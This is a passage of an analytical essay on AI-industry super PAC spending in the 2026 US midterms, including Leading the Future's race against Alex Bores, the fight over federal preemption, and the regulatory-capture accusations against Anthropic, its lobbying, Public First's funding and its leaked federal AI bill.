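The network's first target was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law requiring major AI developers to disclose how they handle safety and to report serious misuse of their models. In *Alex Bores*, a campaign essay for The Nation, Bores (2026) wrote that the industry had lost to him in Albany and didn't want him to repeat the win in Washington. He also wrote that the network's founders had talked of wanting to "make an example" of him. That would fit the Fairshake model, but Bores was not a neutral witness, since he was running on the industry's opposition to him and called its spending "a credential".

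The choice of target is hard to explain as a defense of startups against entry barriers, because the RAISE Act puts its duties on major developers such as OpenAI. The better argument against SB 1047, that liability might stop large developers from releasing open models, applies much less to disclosure and reporting rules.

In late 2025 the network pledged to spend at least $10 million against Bores. According to Stan, it spent a little more than $8.1 million, while Public First, a rival network with backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Those figures add up to about $23.1 million, but *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' joint spending on the race at $21.3 million, based on federal records. If the $8.1 million is right, that total leaves $13.2 million for Bores. The $15 million figure may include spending that Sledge didn't count.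 By either count, Public First spent at least $5 million more than Leading the Future.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in the June 2026 Democratic primary. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so even if the network's money decided the race, it only replaced one supporter of AI rules with another. *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026) quotes a critic who took Leading the Future's silence about the result as a sign that "they know they were not responsible for it". This is weak evidence, because the network may have had other reasons not to celebrate beating a candidate who had made its money his main issue.

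More worryingly, the threat may have influenced people the network never attacked. Bores wrote that the Democratic leadership had told candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI. If that's true, it is the kind of effect the Fairshake model is meant to have. But he did not say who gave the advice, and party leaders might give it for reasons unrelated to super PACs.

### The general election

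AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to White's tracker. Most of it went to primaries. Sledge counted $50.7 million in primary spending by the two main networks, and found shortly before the general election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. WIRED reported that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

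Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the companies had realized how much the public had soured on AI. That is plausible, since Gallup found that seven in ten Americans oppose data centers being built in their community (cited in Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). But giving to safe candidates is half of the Fairshake model, so the network might have chosen the same seats even if AI had been popular.

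The network's largest spending on a competitive seat was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who had filled the seat of her late brother Lindsey in July. White puts the AI money behind her at nearly $4.1 million, and Rouhandeh puts it at $4.5 million. Graham had said in a debate that "we need to build data centers". Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", and an outside group claimed in an ad that data centers were paying for her campaign to avoid regulation. Andrews won in a state that normally elects Republicans. The money may have hurt Graham by making the nickname more believable, but her position on data centers would have been a liability even without it.

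Most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost, according to Fortune's tally. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress on election night, so the tally probably reflects the swing against Republicans more than voters' judgment of either network. Pro-AI groups were more exposed to that swing because they had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, by Rouhandeh's pre-election count.

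White reported that crypto and AI super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races, against $28.3 million on the winning side. The crypto industry's $64 million in Ohio accounts for most of the losing-side spending, so these totals are weak evidence of how Leading the Future performed.

Altman, whose company's president was one of the biggest donors, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

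### Preemption

The network's main demand is a single national AI framework that would override state laws. NOTUS called the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI legislation. That goes a little too far, since Congress could replace state laws with strict federal ones. According to a press article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, both networks support some guardrails, including protections for children online, and differ most over preemption.

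Whether preemption would amount to capture by weakening therefore depends on what replaces the state laws. In 2025, a16z and OpenAI both supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that would have put nothing in its place. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, reported that the House had included the moratorium in a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July, a month before Leading the Future launched. A second attempt at preemption failed in Congress later that year, again because of opposition from both parties.

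The industry did better with the White House. President Trump publicly endorsed preemption in November 2025, shortly after Transformer reported that the head of Build American AI had been there. He then signed an executive order against state AI laws. The visit shows that the group had access, but not that it changed anything, because the administration already held views close to the network's. A president can't repeal state laws by executive order, so the industry still needed Congress.

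Pressure on the states did not always work. In early 2026 the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop his AI transparency bill. Axios reported that he campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his race for the state Senate in June.

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a single national framework as still the industry's central demand in July 2026, and Leading the Future still wanted one in November. The network had spent tens of millions of dollars without getting its main demand from Congress. In December 2026 the members elected in November had not yet taken their seats, so the network's election spending may still affect a later vote.

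### How the network defends itself

In a launch statement quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, Moffatt and Vlasto described "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" and called their network "the counterforce". They said this force wanted to keep American workers from benefiting and to create "a patchwork of regulation". In the press release, the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States. NOTUS reported that in January 2026 Moffatt and Vlasto warned lawmakers against being "distracted by demagoguery".

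None of these statements contains the phrase "regulatory capture" or an accusation that large companies want rules that shut out competitors. The network would find it difficult to make that accusation because it depends on money from OpenAI's president. The charge of inconsistency can apply to Andreessen, who made the capture accusation and funds the network, but these statements don't support applying it to the network itself.

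The phrase "vast force" was an exaggeration in August 2025. The founders of Public First set it up later, to counter Leading the Future. In mid-2026 Axios still described AI safety groups as far behind the industry in fundraising. The phrase fits the Bores race better, since the safety side spent more there, but that spending was partly a response to Leading the Future's threat.

The network's arguments are common in the wider debate. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, coded 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what they call mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, political contributions and officials moving between government and industry. They also recorded how people justified these practices. The most common argument, found in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Others appealed to the national interest or objected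 to inconsistent rules. Leading the Future made all three arguments in its launch statements.

The numbers in Birhane and colleagues' study make it look like stronger evidence of capture than it is. Of the 100 articles, 25 came from a collection that researchers had picked for relevance to the subject, and 75 came from Reuters. The study found lobbying in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second. The two people coding each article agreed exactly on the mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 before discussing their answers. The Reuters articles end in March 2025, before Leading the Future existed. The paper's introduction also wrongly names Mark Zuckerberg as a founder of a super PAC with a16z and Brockman.

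Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether any of these mechanisms changed a regulation. Classifying an argument as a justification for capture also doesn't make it false. For example, conflicting state laws may be expensive for a small company, regardless of who pays for ads making that argument.

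## Anthropic and Public First: what the accused side spends

Leading the Future's launch statements didn't mention "regulatory capture", but David Sacks used the phrase freely. In October 2025, when he was still the White House's AI adviser, he wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes him calling the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

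Sacks was responding to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had just published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. Clark wrote that a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom can turn on the light and find a pile of clothes, but people who look closely at AI find a real creature they don't fully understand. He wanted the public to push AI companies to be more open. The essay was certainly meant to worry people, but asking for openness is very different from asking for licenses.

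Sacks is a separate accuser from a16z, Meta and Leading the Future. He was not one of the four people who gave the network nearly all of its 2025 money, so its spending isn't evidence either way about whether he is a hypocrite. His investments raise the different question of whether he has a conflict of interest.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a prominent Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys", which doesn't help anyone judge the rules.

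Anthropic's chief executive gave the most detailed reply a week after Sacks's post. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that tens of thousands of startups were customers of the company and that damaging them would make no sense. This is a good answer for startups that build products on Anthropic's models, but it doesn't cover startups that train competing models, which are the ones an entry barrier would keep out.

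### California's SB 53

The dispute centered on SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require developers to get a license or an agency's approval before releasing a model.

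Amodei said the law exempts any company below the $500 million line, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He slightly overstated the exemption, because a smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish a basic report on it, report serious safety incidents and respect the law's whistleblower protections. Very few startups can afford to train such a model, and those that can are also able to handle the reporting.

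The revenue threshold makes it hard to argue that SB 53 harms startups. A company that wanted to keep startups out of the market would be unlikely to suggest exempting them from the law's main duties, and Anthropic's own revenue was far above the threshold. The law also hadn't taken effect when Sacks said startups were being damaged, although he was complaining about state laws in general.

His claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for those laws is weaker still. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI said it could "live with it" only after the bill passed. Anthropic's support may well have helped. But state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had already got SB 1047 through the legislature with only lukewarm support from Anthropic.

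### What remains of the accusation

A better version of Sacks's argument is that modest rules lead to stricter ones. In March 2026 he objected to a "permissioning regime", in which developers would need the government's approval to release models. SB 53 created no such regime, but Anthropic's requests grew. In a July statement explaining a political donation, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient". It wanted independent evaluation of dangerous models, civil penalties, and ultimately a way for governments to slow or block a model's deployment.

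The company said it changed its mind because its models had become much more capable. One of them had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. That would be a respectable reason, but a startup that had assumed Anthropic would seek nothing beyond SB 53 would have been wrong within ten months.

Sacks, who had left his White House job by then, repeated the accusation in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) traces the exchange to the investor Gavin Baker, who said on Sacks's podcast that Amodei had predicted Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker's evidence was secondhand, and Anthropic called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down the leading AI companies and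 give smaller competitors an advantage, for example by exempting firms with low revenue or low training costs.

Sacks answered that any AI agency would be like the Department of Motor Vehicles, with models waiting in long queues for approval while China went ahead. Kahn objected that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but a restaurant is cheap to open, and its rivals don't start with a six-month lead. A queue could hurt a developer trying to catch up, even if the agency treated everyone equally. So Sacks has a stronger case against an approval system than he had against SB 53, and the system's details would matter a lot.

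Open models are a harder problem for Anthropic. A developer that sells access to a model can change it or switch it off if a regulator finds a fault, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A rule that lets governments block dangerous releases would therefore probably restrict open developers more. Amodei said he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models", and whether they do would depend on how certain a regulator had to be that a model was safe.

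Anthropic also wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and a crackdown on "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. These measures would hold back Chinese developers, which publish many of the best open models. They may be good for US security, and Amodei says Anthropic gave up significant revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control. But Anthropic has a more obvious commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models than in SB 53.

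A company may also want its existing practices written into law, a possibility raised by a former congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' interviews. Anthropic had published a safety policy in 2023 of roughly the kind SB 53 requires, so complying took little extra work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such policies too, so the law gave Anthropic little advantage over its main competitors. Anthropic might have gained more of an advantage over a large developer that had done less safety work.

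### Anthropic's lobbying

Anthropic began federal lobbying in 2023 and spent $210,000 that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. That was less than a quarter of what a16z spent the same year. In 2025 the company spent $3.1 million, about as much as a16z. Axios reported in *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) that Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026.

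Some of this money paid Anthropic's lobbyists to work on issues other than safety rules, including defense procurement, an Energy Department program and AI in health care. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline, and the company had to negotiate to get them back. This suggests that Anthropic had not captured its federal regulators.

Anthropic also reaches politicians in ways that lobbying totals may not show. In October 2026 it began a "presidential engagement" effort to advise candidates of both parties before the 2028 election, according to Forlini (2026), *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*.

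### Public First and the restricted gifts

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Its main organization is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) tied to three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Public First PAC is bipartisan. The group wants transparency rules for leading developers, export controls on chips, and regulation aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards than the states have.

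Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in 2026, half in February and half in July. That is about six times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in 2025 and the first half of 2026 combined. Anthropic and Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) confirm the second gift. Anthropic says Public First Action may not use either gift to influence elections at any level of government.

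For about two months, almost everyone believed the money could be used to influence elections. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) is typical of the early coverage. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic revealed the restriction only after a reporter asked whether the first gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Until then, Public First had benefited from appearing to have Anthropic's fortune behind its campaigns. Anthropic didn't correct that impression, which reflects poorly on the company given how much it says about transparency.

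The restriction has a limited effect because Public First Action can still use the money for ads that praise a politician without telling people how to vote. It ran one saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him about AI safeguards.

Anthropic's money may also let Public First Action spend more of other donors' money on elections. A 501(c)(4) can't have election work as its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that election work must stay under half of its spending. If Public First Action spends $40 million from Anthropic on public education, it could in principle spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections. The real limit may be lower, and those donors could give to the super PACs directly.

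Most of the other donors are unknown. Public First Action said in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million. Anthropic had given only $20 million by then (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), so at least $60 million came from elsewhere. Some of it may have come from people who own Anthropic shares, but outsiders cannot find out. The group has since announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026).

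That restriction does not apply to Amodei's personal money. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported his gift in July. *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that he and five employees together gave the Public First super PAC more than $2.2 million. The super PAC spent its money supporting candidates who wanted mandatory testing and audits of AI.

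### Comparing the two sides

The lobbying figures below come from federal disclosures. The networks supplied their own fundraising totals. The $48 million comes from an analysis reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The figure for pro-AI groups is Rouhandeh's count from before the election.

| What the figure measures | Those who favor more AI safety rules | Those who oppose most of them |
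|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying, 2025 | Anthropic: $3.1 million | Meta: about $26 million |
| Federal lobbying, second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic: $1.97 million | Meta: $5.99 million |
| Network's own fundraising total | Public First Action: more than $80 million (June 2026) | Leading the Future: more than $140 million (April 2026) |
| Spending on races, 2026 cycle | Safety groups and individual donors: $48 million | Pro-AI groups: $29.5 million |

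The first two rows make the gap in AI lobbying look larger than it is, because Meta's totals cover many other subjects. The fundraising totals are more comparable, since both include nonprofit money and neither can be checked.

The last row is surprising because the safety side seems to have spent more on candidates, even though Leading the Future raised more. The counts don't cover quite the same things, and Meta's super PACs, which worked mainly in state races, could put the industry ahead again if they spent most of the $40 million they kept. Even so, the safety side can no longer claim to have no money. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, was wrong by tens of millions of dollars when he told the Project On Government Oversight in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

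Anthropic's $40 million equals what Meta left in its super PACs for elections after refunds, but Anthropic's money could not be spent on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) misses this difference. It adds Anthropic's money to that of OpenAI, Andreessen, Horowitz and others, and describes the total of more than $180 million as an effort to elect friendly candidates. That total is a useful measure of the AI industry's political money, but not of its election spending or of support for any one policy.

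### Philanthropists, nonprofits and academics

Critics such as the technology publication Pirate Wires point to the philanthropic money behind AI safety groups. Much of it comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, which Curi says has close ties to AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Its main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. A lawmaker who hears the same advice from Anthropic and several nonprofits should know that the nonprofits may share a funder who has had a stake in Anthropic.

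But Open Philanthropy was paying for work on AI risk years before Anthropic was founded in 2021, and gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, so it is hard to see the whole field as a front for Anthropic. Nor are all the donors trying to advance Anthropic's interests. Curi names an OpenAI researcher among them, and reports that Greg Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. Another donor, the cryptocurrency investor Jacob Eliosoff, said he gave because he didn't want industry money to silence politicians as it had in 2024.

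Evidence about Anthropic's motives isn't evidence about the motives of academics and nonprofits that support AI regulation. An academic who supports testing rules gains nothing when a competitor of Anthropic has to pay for tests, and a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI is asking for something that would wreck Anthropic's business. These people may still help a company get a self-serving law, as the sincere Baptists do in Yandle's model, and they can be wrong about AI even if no company has influenced them.

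### The leaked bill

The difference became public on October 16, 2026, when Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators of AI models would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

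This is nearly the opposite of the regime Sacks had warned about. A developer would not have to wait for an agency's approval, and the government would bear the burden of proof. If Anthropic was trying to build an entry barrier, an approval requirement would have been the most useful part, and it left that out. Large developers might still find the bill's other duties easier to meet than small ones would, but overall the leak makes the capture accusation less plausible.

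The draft bill makes regulatory capture by weakening the rules more plausible, because Anthropic had privately drafted rules for its own industry that were softer than the leading alternative and would have removed some of the state rules it was already subject to. In July Anthropic had called its policy framework the strongest proposal "from any frontier lab or policymaker to date". Like that framework, the bill included a power to block models, but a court might struggle to find that a catastrophe was imminent before a new model had been released.

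Anthropic could reply that a weaker bill has a better chance of getting 60 votes in the Senate, and that it has always preferred one federal standard to many state ones. Both points are fair, and Meta and Leading the Future also argue for a single federal standard. The preemption clause is more awkward for Anthropic because it had given $40 million to a group that opposes preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. Anthropic said the clause was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Whether the bill would weaken existing protections depends largely on which state laws the new wording leaves in force.
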